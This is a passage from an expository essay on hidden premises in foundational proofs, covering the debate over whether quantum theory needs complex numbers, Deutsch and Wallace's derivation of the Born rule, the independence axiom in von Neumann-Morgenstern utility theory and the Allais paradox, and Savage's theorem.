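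*Quantum theory based on real numbers can be experimentally falsified* openly states the crucial premise as its fourth postulate. The postulate has two parts, which *Schrödinger's real-valued equation revisited* (2026) lists separately. The first is that systems combine by the tensor product. The second is that the joint state of two independent sources is a product state, meaning one with no correlations at all, not even undetectable ones.

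Weilenmann, Gisin and Sekatski (2025), in *Partial independence suffices to prove real Hilbert spaces insufficient in quantum physics*, worked out how much depends on the second part. The test works even if the sources are not perfectly independent. For the real theory to reach 8.49, the sources would have to share one bit of entanglement, the most that a pair of real two-level systems can have.

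Renou and colleagues knew of other real-number formulations that recover every quantum prediction, but set them aside because each breaks at least one of the postulates. *In defense of real quantum theory* (2021) objected almost immediately that the test excludes only real theories that respect the formalism of the complex theory, and questioned that requirement.

### Changing the combination rule

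In *Quantum mechanics based on real numbers*, Barrios Hita, Trushechkin and colleagues (2026) replace the fourth postulate with the physical requirement that an operation on one system has no measurable effect on another. They give each system a "flag", a two-level label that distinguishes real from imaginary parts.

In the complex theory, multiplying the state of one system by i and the state of another by −i leaves their joint state unchanged, because i × −i is 1. In the real version it turns both flags, and under the ordinary tensor product the result is a new state. Two two-level systems with flags therefore have 16 real coordinates, while the complex theory needs only 8. Barrios Hita and colleagues treat states that differ only in this way as the same state. This removes the extra coordinates and makes the real version an exact translation of the complex theory, so all their predictions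 agree.

Hoffreumon and Woods (2026), in *The Locality of Quantum Theory Does Not Require Complex Numbers*, reach a similar theory by defining a new way to multiply matrices. Under their rule a two-level system has K = 4 and a pair has K = 16, so this theory passes the count that the older real theory fails. Hardy's axiom therefore excludes real numbers only when they are combined by the tensor product in the usual way. In a second construction, they keep the tensor product but allow the matrices representing states to have negative eigenvalues.

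They also argue that some axioms in the case against real numbers took their familiar form because physicists had already assumed complex numbers. Early quantum theorists described separate systems by operations that can be applied in either order, and adopted the tensor product only later. The charge is that physicists unconsciously worked backwards, since people who learned the complex theory first would find its rule for combining systems too natural to question.

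Feng, Ren and Vedral (2026), in *Locality implies Complex Numbers in Quantum Mechanics*, reply that the new rule hides a nonlocal step. Combining two flags requires comparing them. The joint flag is 0 if they match, with a minus sign if both are 1, and 1 if they differ. Because the two systems may be far apart, they conclude that the real-number theory contains a hidden connection between distant places. They accept that the experiments don't rule out such a theory, just as Bell tests rule out local hidden variables but not nonlocal ones.

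Hoffreumon and Woods answer that this reply defines locality by the usual tensor product, which is the rule in dispute. Nobody could send a signal by comparing the flags, since the theory makes the same predictions as ordinary quantum theory. The objection is therefore serious only if the flags are physical. If they are just notation, the theory may be the complex one rewritten, which is the view of *The Requirement of (at least) Complex Structure for Quantum Mechanics* (2026). On this view, the real constructions are only "nominally real", because they contain a matrix whose square is minus the identity and which therefore plays the role of i.

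### Whether the sources were independent

In *Quantum theory based on real numbers cannot be experimentally falsified* (2026), Hoffreumon and Woods keep the ordinary tensor product but question the assumption about sources. They call two sources operationally independent if no separate measurements on them reveal a correlation. Only product states satisfy this in the complex theory, but other states do too in the real theory, because sources can share the undetectable correlations described above. They prove that, with such sources, the real theory reproduces every prediction of the complex theory for any finite network.

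Moradi Kalarde, Xu and Renou (2026), in *Comment on "Quantum theory based on real numbers cannot be experimentally falsified"*, accept the proof but deny that a lack of visible correlation amounts to independence. Their counterexample is a state of fermions, the family of particles that includes electrons. A measurement at either of two locations can only check whether a particle is there, and the results at the two locations look like unrelated coin tosses. But two laboratories that share nothing can't prepare this state. A joint measurement reveals the difference, because one result has probability ½ instead of the ¼ that independent sources would give.

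Moradi Kalarde and colleagues add that the rival formulations unsurprisingly recover the complex theory, because its structure motivates their assumptions. Each side now says the other took a premise from the theory under test.

In October 2026 Hoffreumon and Woods replied that no experiment can certify that two sources are in a product state, and that they weren't offering a better definition of independence. They compare the experimenter to a colour-blind person choosing pens, who may well pick two red ones but can't check that neither is green. A joint measurement would help only if the experimenter already knew how to describe the devices, including how many dimensions they have, but the limit of 7.66 was supposed to hold for any number of dimensions.

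Nobody in this exchange disputes the limit. Renou and his colleagues hold that laboratories with nothing in common produce product states, and conclude that the experiments refute the real theory. Hoffreumon and Woods reply that the experiments refute only the combination of the real theory with that premise. Experimental scientists routinely assume that separate devices share no undetectable connection, and giving this up to avoid i is a major concession. But the wider claim that quantum theory needs complex numbers doesn't follow, since Barrios Hita and colleagues avoid them without any hidden correlation between sources. The review *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) suitably limits the result to a difference in predictions for networks where tensor-product states represent independent sources.

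### Deriving probability from rational choice

Each possible result of a quantum measurement has a number called its amplitude. By the Born rule, the probability of the result is the square of the amplitude's size. In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch tried to derive this rule from premises that don't mention probability.

Deutsch's derivation most interests people who accept the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the universe. Since every result occurs, it is unclear what a probability could be. He takes it to be the weight a rational agent gives a branch when deciding how to act. The philosopher David Wallace later turned the argument into a theorem with explicit axioms, several close to Leonard Savage's axioms for choice under uncertainty.

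Zhang's *Summing to Uncertainty* (2026) sets out Deutsch's proof and its assumptions. The proof begins with a case in which an electron's amplitudes for up and down are equal and the agent values every dollar equally.

1. A bet pays $10 if the result is up and nothing if it is down. Call its value to her V.
2. Taking the other side of the bet is worth −V. She then pays $10 if the result is up and nothing if it is down.
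3. A certain $10 on top of this raises the value to 10 − V. Overall, she now receives nothing if the result is up and $10 if it is down.
4. This is the original bet with the prizes exchanged. Since the amplitudes are equal, the exchange makes no difference to her, so V = 10 − V, and V is $5.

The fourth and last step requires her not to care which branch carries which label. Suppose she always gives the up branch a weight of 0.7. She then values the original bet at $7 and the exchanged bet at $3, which is $10 − $7, so she satisfies the first three steps and violates only the fourth.

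Howard Barnum, Carlton Caves and colleagues objected in 2000 that Deutsch's proof relied on a crucial hidden assumption of this kind. They compared it to the old principle that one should treat alternatives as equally probable without a reason to favour any of them. To apply that principle here, one must already accept that amplitudes are related to probability.

Wallace made the assumption explicit and defended it. Suppose that, in each branch, a machine pays the prize and then erases every trace of whether the spin was up or down. The original bet and the exchanged bet then end in the same quantum state. In the many-worlds interpretation, this state is all there is, so an agent who valued the bets differently would be valuing one physical future in two ways. This is a good reply for someone who accepts many worlds and doesn't mind the erasure, but a much weaker one for someone who thinks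 that only one result occurs, because the quantum state may then not determine everything she cares about.

### Splitting a branch

Deutsch handles unequal amplitudes by subdividing branches. Suppose the squared amplitudes are ⅓ for up and ⅔ for down. A further measurement, made only if the result is down, can split the down branch into two with squared amplitudes of ⅓ each. The three branches are now equal, so by an extension of the first argument each has a weight of ⅓. If the agent doesn't care about the split, down must have had a weight of ⅔ before it.

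The table gives the value, under three rules, of a bet that pays $10 if the outcome is down. One of the rules is a counter-model that Zhang uses, in which weights are proportional to the fourth power of the amplitude instead of the square.

| Rule for weighting branches | Before the split | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| Born rule | $6.67 | $6.67 |
| Every branch counts equally | $5.00 | $6.67 |
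| Fourth power of the amplitude | $8.00 | $6.67 |

All three rules agree about equal branches. Only indifference to splitting separates them, so the derivation is no more credible than that premise.

Branch counting, the rule in the second row, is the natural rival, and someone who favours it will reject the premise. She may think it matters whether one or two future people receive the prize. Wallace gives two replies. One is that branches have no definite number. They separate through decoherence, in which interaction with the surroundings suppresses interference between them, and their number depends on how finely one describes the result. An agent therefore can't follow a rule that requires counting them.

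His other reply is that a branch counter's preferences are inconsistent over time. Both halves of the down branch pay $10, so once the first result is in, none of the agent's successors cares whether the further measurement takes place. Yet a branch counter would pay up to $1.67 beforehand to arrange it. The same argument works against the fourth-power rule, since an agent who follows that rule would pay to prevent the measurement. But the argument assumes that an agent shouldn't care about something if none of her successors will. A branch counter could answer that each successor considers only his own branch, while she is choosing how many successors there will be. She would find it harder to answer the argument that branches can't be counted.

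That argument leads to the charge of circularity. Decoherence never removes interference completely, and physicists neglect what remains because its amplitude is tiny. In 2007 the philosopher David Baker objected that this is justified only if a tiny amplitude means a tiny probability, which is part of what Deutsch and Wallace set out to prove. Wallace answers that a tiny amplitude is a tiny difference in the physical state, and that such differences stay tiny under the laws of quantum theory. In a 2015 reply, Richard Dawid and Karim Thébault called the whole approach incoherent. They argued that calling a difference negligible must imply something about what observers will find, and they saw no plausible way to explain this without probabilities.

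This charge concerns the existence of branches, not the axioms of rational choice. Wallace explains why the mathematics of separate branches closely approximates the full state, but he explains less well why an agent should ignore a branch with a tiny amplitude if it contains people.

### The premise that probabilities add

Zhang traces a different premise, additivity, through five derivations of the Born rule. Additivity means that the value of "one result or the other" is the sum of their separate values. It enters Deutsch's proof at the third step, where adding a guaranteed $10 to a bet raises the bet's value by exactly $10. If the bet's value is a weighted sum of its prizes, this holds only when the weights add up to 1. Zhang argues that the step therefore already contains part of probability theory, although Deutsch presented it as a near-truism about receiving two payments.

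Andrew Gleason's 1957 theorem, which Barnum and colleagues faulted Deutsch for ignoring, openly assumes additivity and derives the Born rule for systems with at least three distinguishable states. Paul Busch extended the result to two-state systems in 2003 by assuming additivity for a wider class of measurements. Wojciech Zurek started from symmetries of entangled states and assumed only that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add to 1. According to Zhang, this establishes additivity only when the probabilities are ratios of whole numbers. Zhang also finds a contradiction in James Hartle's derivation from infinitely repeated measurements, and removes it by assuming additivity.

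Francesco Logiurato and Augusto Smerzi claimed that additivity follows from non-contextuality, the condition that the value of a result doesn't depend on which other results the measurement can distinguish. Zhang gives a counter-model for a two-state system, which assigns ¼ to every single result and 1 to certainty. These values never depend on the rest of the measurement, but ¼ + ¼ isn't 1. Logiurato and Smerzi had required the values in every measurement to add up to 1 and called this normalization, so their definition already included additivity.

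Additivity also does not imply non-contextuality. Zhang's counter-model here gives each of N results the value 1/N, which is branch counting. The values add up within any one measurement, but they change when someone subdivides a result. Deutsch assumes non-contextuality without saying so at the step of his proof where he splits the branch.

*Local Uniqueness of the Born Rule on Categories with Complex-Weighted Morphisms* (Ustun, 2026) derives the rule without starting from Hilbert space, but it too lists a form of additivity among its axioms. If a particle can arrive by two routes and interference averages out, its probability of arriving must be the sum of the probabilities for each route. For two amplitudes of size 1, the squared size of their sum averages 2, which equals 1 + 1. The fourth power averages 6 rather than 2, so the axiom excludes a fourth-power rule.

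The derivations start from very different ideas about bets, symmetry and repeated trials, but they all assume additivity, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhang mostly examines the original version of each derivation and leaves Wallace's theorem for later work. Assuming additivity begs the question against someone who doubts that probability has any place in a universe where every result occurs, but not against someone who accepts that results have probabilities and wonders only why the amplitude is squared.

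## The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem and its unlisted independence axiom

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is about lotteries and takes probabilities as given. A lottery here is any list of outcomes with a probability for each. A guaranteed outcome is therefore a lottery with one entry, and a lottery can be a prize in another lottery.

Economists now usually state the theorem with four axioms, following a 1967 version by Niels Erik Jensen.

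1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if she likes P at least as much as Q, and Q at least as much as R, then she likes P at least as much as R.
3. Continuity: if she prefers P to Q and Q to R, then some mixture of P and R is better than Q and some other mixture of them is worse.
4. Independence: if she prefers P to Q, then she also prefers a lottery that gives P with some probability and R otherwise to one that gives Q with the same probability and R otherwise.

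An agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when we can assign utilities to the outcomes so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

### A proof with three drinks

Von Neumann and Morgenstern imagined someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. Their example, with some made-up numbers added, shows how the proof works.

1. Fix the scale. Tea is the best outcome and gets a utility of 1. Milk is the worst and gets 0.
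2. Find a match for coffee. Offer her a choice between coffee and a ticket that gives tea with probability p and milk otherwise. She prefers the ticket when p is near 1 and the coffee when p is near 0. Completeness means that she has an answer for every p, and continuity means that at some p she is indifferent. Suppose this happens at 0.7. Coffee then has a utility of 0.7.
3. Substitute. Take a lottery with a 50% chance of coffee, a 20% chance of tea and a 30% chance of milk. By independence, she doesn't mind if somebody replaces the coffee with its matching ticket. (The axiom as stated is about preference, but with the other three it implies the same rule for indifference.) A 50% chance of a 70% chance of tea is a 35% chance, so she now has a 55% chance of tea and a 45% chance of milk.
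4. Compare. The same substitution turns an 80% chance of coffee and a 20% chance of milk into a 56% chance of tea. This is better than 55%, so she prefers the second lottery.

The first lottery has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.55, and the second has 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. So a lottery's expected utility is the chance of tea that remains after all the substitutions. Transitivity links the steps. The last step also uses independence, because the two final lotteries differ only in 1% of the probability, which goes to tea in one and to milk in the other.

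The third step also assumes that the agent cares only about the overall probabilities, not about how many draws produce them. Modern versions usually build this premise into the definition of a lottery. Someone who enjoys or dreads the suspense of a second draw violates it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern knew this, and held that nobody could formulate a "specific utility of gambling" within their system without contradiction.

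### How independence entered the original proof

Von Neumann and Morgenstern presented their expected utility theory in their 1944 book on games and added the proof as an appendix to the 1947 edition. Neither edition lists independence among the axioms. *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995) explains where the theory assumes it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's original axioms are about abstract objects called utilities, which can be mixed in given probabilities. On the reading that makes sense of the proof, each utility is a class of lotteries among which the agent is indifferent. If the agent is indifferent between coffee and a lottery ticket, the two therefore count as a single object. Mixing that object half and half with milk has only one result, so the agent must also be indifferent between a 50% chance of coffee and a 50% chance of the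 ticket, with milk otherwise in both cases. The notation therefore assumes independence, though no listed axiom states it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared utilities to masses. Replacing one of two joined objects with another of equal mass leaves the total mass unchanged. Fishburn and Wakker point out that experience has established this for mass but not for gambles, where experiments often find the opposite.

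Von Neumann and Morgenstern expected readers to accuse them of postulating the numerical scale they claimed to derive, since they seemed to take for granted that one preference can be larger than another. They answered that they had assumed only that people can combine imagined events with probabilities, and continued, "And therefore the same must be assumed for the utilities attached to them". They were right that they hadn't assumed a scale. But Fishburn and Wakker identify this step from events to utilities as the place where independence enters, so the reply itself contains the hidden premise.

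Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". Someone who defines utility this way will naturally treat lotteries as interchangeable when an agent is indifferent between them, and can overlook that this is a premise as easily as Cox overlooked strict monotonicity. Adding the missing premise makes each proof valid.

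### How economists found the premise and came to accept it

Economists and mathematicians began discussing independence in the late 1940s, when they noticed that maximizing expected utility implies it, so they found the axiom by working backwards from the conclusion. In a December 1949 memo, Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation explained that the 1944 theory needed such an axiom, but few people took notice. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the first statements of it in the same 1950 issue of *Econometrica*, and neither claimed to have invented it. In 1952, Edmond Malinvaud published the explanation of how von Neumann and Morgenstern had used it. They replied in the preface to their 1953 edition that their discussion had covered the "relevant substrate" of the axiom, but they still didn't list it.

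Paul Samuelson was the most prominent doubter. *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (Moscati 2016) reports that he wrote three papers attacking the axioms between mid-April and early May 1950. He was also unimpressed by Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage's use of the theory to argue that people buy both insurance and lottery tickets because the utility of money follows a curve that bends one way and then the other. *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017) quotes his response that there was as much to learn about gambling "from Dostoyevsky as from Pascal".

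Friedman and Savage had also claimed in 1948 that a condition weaker than independence was enough for the theorem, namely that a mixture of two lotteries is never better than the better one or worse than the worse one. Samuelson convinced Savage that this was wrong and that the theorem needed the full independence axiom. In 1983, Soo Hong Chew and Peter Fishburn published theories that serve as counter-models, in which every mixture ranks between its parts but the agent need not maximize expected utility.

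Savage in turn convinced Samuelson that independence was reasonable, first by arguing that anyone who violates it will accept a losing set of bets. In the summer of 1950 Samuelson found an argument he liked better, based on the fact that only one outcome of a lottery can occur. By 1952 he firmly supported expected utility. Moscati reports that the correspondence also led Savage to revise his reasons for supporting it.

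Samuelson's change of mind is some evidence that the independence axiom doesn't beg the question. He doubted the conclusion and knew that the axiom would lead to it, yet he accepted the axiom for reasons that can be stated without mentioning expected utility. But other people heard the same reasons and remained unconvinced.

The mathematics of independence is older than the theorem. Fishburn and Wakker find it in work on averages by Mitio Nagumo and Andrey Kolmogorov in 1930 and by de Finetti in 1931. De Finetti's condition is that replacing some of the numbers in a list with their own average leaves the overall average unchanged. For example, the average of 2, 4 and 9 is 5, and replacing 2 and 4 with two 3s leaves it at 5. The median does not meet this condition, because the same replacement changes it from 4 to 3. Under some regularity conditions, every summary that meets the condition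 is an ordinary average taken after converting the numbers to some scale, just as expected utility is an average taken after converting money into utility.

So nobody invented the condition to rescue the 1944 proof, and de Finetti didn't mention gambles when he wrote about it. But the same history shows that the axiom is close to the theorem's conclusion. The axiom separates averages from other summaries, so someone who doubts that a gamble is worth the average value of its prizes needs a further reason to accept it. The agreement between different theorems is also less impressive than it looks, because some of their assumptions are related. De Finetti called his condition associativity, and Fishburn and Wakker show that a close relative of independence follows from a generalized form of the associativity equation that Cox used.

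### Doing without completeness or continuity

Buchak's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes four major challenges to expected utility. Infinite or unbounded value is a problem for continuity, goods that can't be compared are a problem for completeness, and aversion to risk is a problem for independence. Imprecise probabilities are a problem for the theorem's starting assumption that every lottery comes with known probabilities.

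Unlike independence, completeness was on von Neumann and Morgenstern's list of axioms, but they had doubts about it. They thought it might be more realistic to allow for people who can neither rank two alternatives nor call them equally desirable. They called the existence of such people a "question of fact" that deserved further study. They added that their critics, economists who refused to measure utility, needed completeness too. These economists used indifference curves, which connect combinations of goods that a person likes equally, and the curves don't exist if she can't compare all the combinations.

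In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), Aumann developed a parallel theory for agents who can't compare some lotteries. He thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, and found it hard to accept even as an ideal of rationality. His theory still has a utility function that gives higher expected utility to whichever lottery the agent prefers. But higher expected utility no longer implies a preference, because the function also assigns numbers to lotteries she can't compare. Other functions that rank those lotteries differently would represent her preferences equally well.

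Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, represent the preferences with a set of utility functions. The agent likes P at least as much as Q if and only if every function in the set gives P at least as high an expected utility as Q.

Suppose a patient can have one treatment that offers 20 years of life at 70% quality or another that offers 15 years at 90% quality. Her set contains two functions, one that counts only years and one that counts only quality. They rank the treatments in opposite orders, so she has no preference between them. If a doctor improves the first treatment to 21 years, she prefers the improved version to the original, because one function ranks it higher and the other ranks them equally. But she still has no preference between the improved version and the second treatment. Incomparability differs from indifference in this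 respect, because if she had been indifferent between the original treatments, she would now prefer the improved version to the second treatment.

Dropping continuity changes less. Melvin Hausner showed in the early 1950s that an agent who satisfies the other three axioms still maximizes expected utility, but each utility may be a list of numbers instead of a single number. The agent compares two lotteries by the first number and uses the second only to break a tie. For example, someone who won't accept any risk of death for money might put survival first and dollars second. She would turn down ten dollars if taking it added one chance in a trillion of dying, but between two equally safe options she would take the one with more money.

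Most people's behaviour doesn't fit this description, since they will risk driving across town to save a few dollars. Anyone who did fit it would rarely use the second number, because almost every action slightly changes the chance of survival. In most situations her choices would look like those of someone who maximizes the expected value of the first number alone. So the objections to continuity barely weaken the forecast that advanced AI systems will act as maximizers. Incomplete preferences are a bigger problem for that forecast, because an agent who has them may not maximize any single quantity.

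### The Allais gambles

The best-known objection to independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who presented it at a conference in Paris in May 1952. In the version below, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| B | nothing | $500 million | $100 million |
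| C | $100 million | $100 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $500 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B because A makes them rich for certain. They also prefer D to C, since a 10% chance of $500 million seems better than an 11% chance of $100 million.

No utility function fits both choices. Let the utility of winning nothing be 0, that of $100 million be 1 and that of $500 million be x.

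- Preferring A to B requires 1 > 0.89 + 0.10x, so x is less than 1.1.
- Preferring D to C requires 0.10x > 0.11, so x is more than 1.1.

The calculation doesn't restrict x, so ordinary caution about money can't explain the pattern. Someone who gets little extra satisfaction from the last $400 million has a low x and should choose A and C. The pattern conflicts with independence. A and B give the same prize for tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. Changing that shared prize from $100 million to nothing turns the first pair into the second, and under the axiom this change should not affect the preference.

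Savage made the common choices when Allais put a similar pair of problems to him. In his 1954 book he reports that he then arranged the gambles by ticket number, as in the table. In each problem, if the ticket is between 12 and 100, it makes no difference which gamble he has chosen. So he considered only tickets 1 to 11, where both problems offer the same choice between a certain prize and ten chances in eleven of a prize five times as large. He preferred the certain prize, and concluded that he should choose A and C.

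Savage was still attracted to D, but he regarded his first answer as a mistake. He compared himself to a man buying a car for more than $2,000 who is tempted to add a radio for another $94 because the difference seems trivial. The man then realizes that he would never pay $94 for a radio if he already owned the car.

This is an example of reflective equilibrium, in which Savage resolved a conflict between a principle and a judgement by giving up the judgement. The method didn't require that choice, and Allais instead kept the judgement and rejected the principle. Savage was also not neutral, because between 1950 and 1952 he had made independence the central axiom of his own theory. This put him in the position that Lipton warned about. Less involved people seem harder to persuade. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people written arguments against the choices they had made in Allais's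 problem, and few changed their answers.

Savage's table also ties both gambles to the same draw, so that D loses and C wins on ticket 1, whereas Allais's question specifies only the probabilities of the prizes. Fishburn and Wakker note that this addition is justified only if an agent is indifferent between any two gambles with the same probabilities of the same prizes. Someone who fears regret may not be. If C and D depend on one draw, she may choose C, because if she chose D and drew ticket 1, she would know that C would have won. If they depend on separate draws, she may choose D. She follows Savage's reasoning wherever the gambles share a draw, yet can still give the common answers to Allais's question. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) therefore suggests that the debate between Allais and Savage could focus on this assumption and on transitivity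 instead of on independence.

Describing the outcomes more finely can also reconcile the common choices with the axiom. Ending up with nothing after turning down a certain $100 million may feel much worse than ending up with nothing in a gamble that usually pays nothing. If so, "nothing" is a different outcome in B than in D, and the calculation above doesn't apply. Normative decision theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents it, sets aside questions about which desires are appropriate, so it has no obvious grounds for forbidding this distinction. But the reply doesn't help someone who wouldn't feel the difference and wants the guarantee in A for its own sake.

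### Theories that give up independence

In 1982 John Quiggin proposed a formula that allows for such a person. It starts with the utility of the worst prize and, going up from worst to best, adds each increase in utility multiplied by a weight. In expected utility theory, the weight is the probability of getting that prize or a better one. In Quiggin's theory, the weight can be any increasing function of that probability that is 0 at 0 and 1 at 1.

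Suppose the weight is the square of the probability and $500 million has a utility of 2. Gamble B offers a 99% chance of at least $100 million and a 10% chance of $500 million, and each step up adds 1 to the utility. B is therefore worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901.

| Gamble | Expected utility | Value with squared probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.0000 |
| B | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
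| D | 0.20 | 0.0200 |

With the squared weights, the agent prefers A to B and D to C, as many people do. An expected-utility maximizer with the same utilities chooses B and D. Quiggin's agent satisfies the other three axioms, so those axioms don't imply expected-utility maximization without independence. In his theory, independence still holds among lotteries whose outcomes keep the same ranking.

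Mark Machina proposed another alternative in 1982. He assumed only that preferences change smoothly as probabilities change. For small changes to a given lottery, the agent behaves approximately like an expected-utility maximizer, but her utilities can differ depending on which lottery she starts from. Fishburn went further and dropped transitivity. In his theory, a number represents how strongly the agent prefers one lottery to another, and individual lotteries need not have values of their own.

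Critics of expected utility also worked backwards. Fishburn says in a survey that theorists designed the new theories to fit known violations "without giving up too much of the mathematical elegance" of the old one. Quiggin's formula fits Allais's gambles because he chose a form that could fit them. So if designing axioms to reach a known result were enough to discredit a theory, it would discredit most of the alternatives too.

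### Whether it matters what might have happened

Samuelson's reason was that the outcomes of a lottery exclude one another. When people consume goods together, the value of one can depend on the other, as a left shoe is worth more to someone who has the right shoe. But nobody receives the prizes for ticket 1 and ticket 12 together, so it is hard to see how one could affect the value of the other. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had mentioned this point in 1944 but didn't turn it into an axiom.

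In Savage's more everyday example, a businessman would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrats would win. He should therefore buy it without waiting for the result.

Fishburn and Wakker suggest that this is so convincing because independence resembles the principle that improving one part of something, while leaving the rest alone, improves the whole. But they regard independence as a very special use of the principle. Ordinarily one can rank the parts before looking at the whole, as when a shopper knows that more apples are better than fewer. In a compound lottery the parts are themselves lotteries, and the axiom requires that their ranking as parts match their ranking as complete gambles, which someone with Allais's preferences denies.

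The philosopher Lara Buchak systematically defends such a person. She uses a formula like Quiggin's, but as an account of what is rational instead of a description of what people do. On her view, how an agent should choose depends on utilities, probabilities, and how much weight the agent decides to give to worse outcomes compared with better ones. A gamble as a whole has features, such as its worst result and the spread of its results, that no single outcome has. Replacing $100 million with nothing on ticket 1 removes a guarantee from gamble A but not from gamble C, which had none.

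This is a good answer to Samuelson, because Buchak can accept what his argument shows, that one prize doesn't alter the value of another. She denies only that a gamble's value has to be built up from its outcomes one at a time. Someone who replies that only the outcomes can matter, each in proportion to its probability, has assumed expected utility.

A better argument for independence is that violating it has drawbacks that the violator herself may recognize. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues that anyone who violates the axiom will face some choices in which she would prefer not to have information. The agent with squared weights, who prefers A to B, is an example. Suppose that before choosing she can find out, for free, whether the ticket is between 1 and 11. If it isn't, she gets $100 million either way. If it is, she has to choose between a certain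 $100 million, worth 1, and a 10-in-11 chance of $500 million, worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65. She would take the chance. Accepting the information therefore leaves her, in effect, with gamble B, which she likes less than A, so by her initial preferences she would do better to refuse it.

Most people would find it odd to refuse free and relevant information, and the argument doesn't assume that they already accept expected utility. It does assume that once the agent learns something, she evaluates her remaining options afresh and ignores what might have happened. Fishburn and Wakker describe how several theorists split independence into separate principles about choices over time, then rejected whichever seemed least tenable. Edward McClennen, for instance, argued that a rational agent can make a plan at the start and keep to it. Such an agent could choose A, accept the information and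 still take the certain $100 million. Buchak instead holds that it can be rational to decline free information. Neither answer is absurd, but each gives up something that many people take for granted about rational choice. The money-pump arguments against violators of independence rely on the same gap between an agent's plans and her later preferences.

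## Savage's theorem and the axioms that make the proof work

The lotteries of von Neumann and Morgenstern come with stated probabilities, but most decisions don't. A cook, for example, isn't told the chance that an egg is rotten. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage derived an agent's probabilities and utilities together from her preferences alone.

In Savage's theory, states are the ways the world might be, outcomes are what the agent can end up with, and an act assigns an outcome to every state. Gaifman and Liu, in *Context-dependent Utilities*, retell Savage's example of John, who is making an omelet. He has five good eggs in the bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

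| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |

Savage's main axioms are these.

1. Ordering: the agent's preferences among acts are complete and transitive.
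2. The sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same outcome in some states, her preference between them depends only on the other states. Replacing the shared outcome with a different shared outcome changes nothing.
3. State-independent ranking: if she prefers one outcome to another for certain, she also prefers to have it in any event she considers possible, other things being equal.
4. Irrelevance of stakes: which of two events she would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize.
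5. Non-triviality: she isn't indifferent between all acts.
6. Small events: if she prefers one act to another, then for any outcome, however good or bad, she can divide the states into finitely many events so small that putting this outcome into either act, on any one of the events, doesn't reverse her preference.

A seventh axiom covers acts with infinitely many possible outcomes.

The sure-thing principle is Savage's counterpart to independence, and the common choices in Allais's problem violate it. It lets Savage define what it means for an agent to prefer one act to another "given rain". She does if she prefers the first act once both are changed to have the same outcome in dry weather. The principle ensures that her preference doesn't depend on what that shared outcome is.

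The conclusion of Savage's story about the businessman and the election then follows in two steps. Suppose an agent prefers f to g given rain and also given dry weather. Replacing g's outcomes for rain with f's gives an act she prefers to g. Replacing the outcomes for dry weather as well gives f, which she prefers to the intermediate act. By transitivity, she prefers f to g.

### How bets turn into probabilities

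Savage's proof first finds the probabilities and then uses them to measure utility.

1. Rank the events. If the agent would rather win a prize if Ada wins a race than if Bea does, she considers Ada's victory more probable. The axiom about stakes ensures that a different prize would give the same answer.
2. Check that probabilities can add. Let both bets also pay if Cleo wins. Since they now share an outcome in that event, the sure-thing principle says to ignore it, so "Ada or Cleo" must be more probable than "Bea or Cleo".
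3. Turn the ranking into numbers. Four tosses of a coin can produce 16 sequences. If she is indifferent about which sequence to bet on, each has a probability of 1/16. If she would rather bet on the egg being rotten than on any three sequences, but would rather bet on four sequences than on the egg, her probability for a rotten egg is between 3/16 and 4/16. Ten tosses narrow the range to 1/1,024. The axiom about small events guarantees that divisions this fine, and finer, always exist.
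4. Measure utility. For any act, find an event such that getting the best outcome if it happens and the worst otherwise is exactly as good as the act. The event's probability is the act's utility, just as a 70% chance of tea measured the utility of coffee.

The additivity that Zhang found in every derivation of the Born rule therefore enters Savage's theorem through the sure-thing principle. A doubter can at least judge that principle as a claim about choices, without first accepting that degrees of belief should be additive.

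### Infinitely many states and impossible omelets

The axiom about small events rules out John's problem because it has only two states. He can't alter an act on any event smaller than "good" or "rotten", and putting a catastrophe in either state would reverse many of his preferences. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, points out that Savage's axioms give each individual state a probability of zero, which is possible only with infinitely many states. John could still maximize expected utility with two, so the axiom is structural. It plays the same role as the density condition in the repairs to Cox's theorem, and adding imaginary coin tosses to the problem satisfies both.

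Savage chose the strength of this axiom with the proof in mind. He wrote that a slightly weaker axiom would give him the probabilities, but that he would need the stronger one for the utilities. Other theorists have since avoided the axiom. *Savage's theorem with a finite number of states* (1992) replaces it with continuity and an analogue of independence. According to Baccelli's *Expected Utility in 3D* (2021), avoiding the axiom usually means requiring a rich supply of outcomes, such as every possible sum of money, instead of a rich supply of states.

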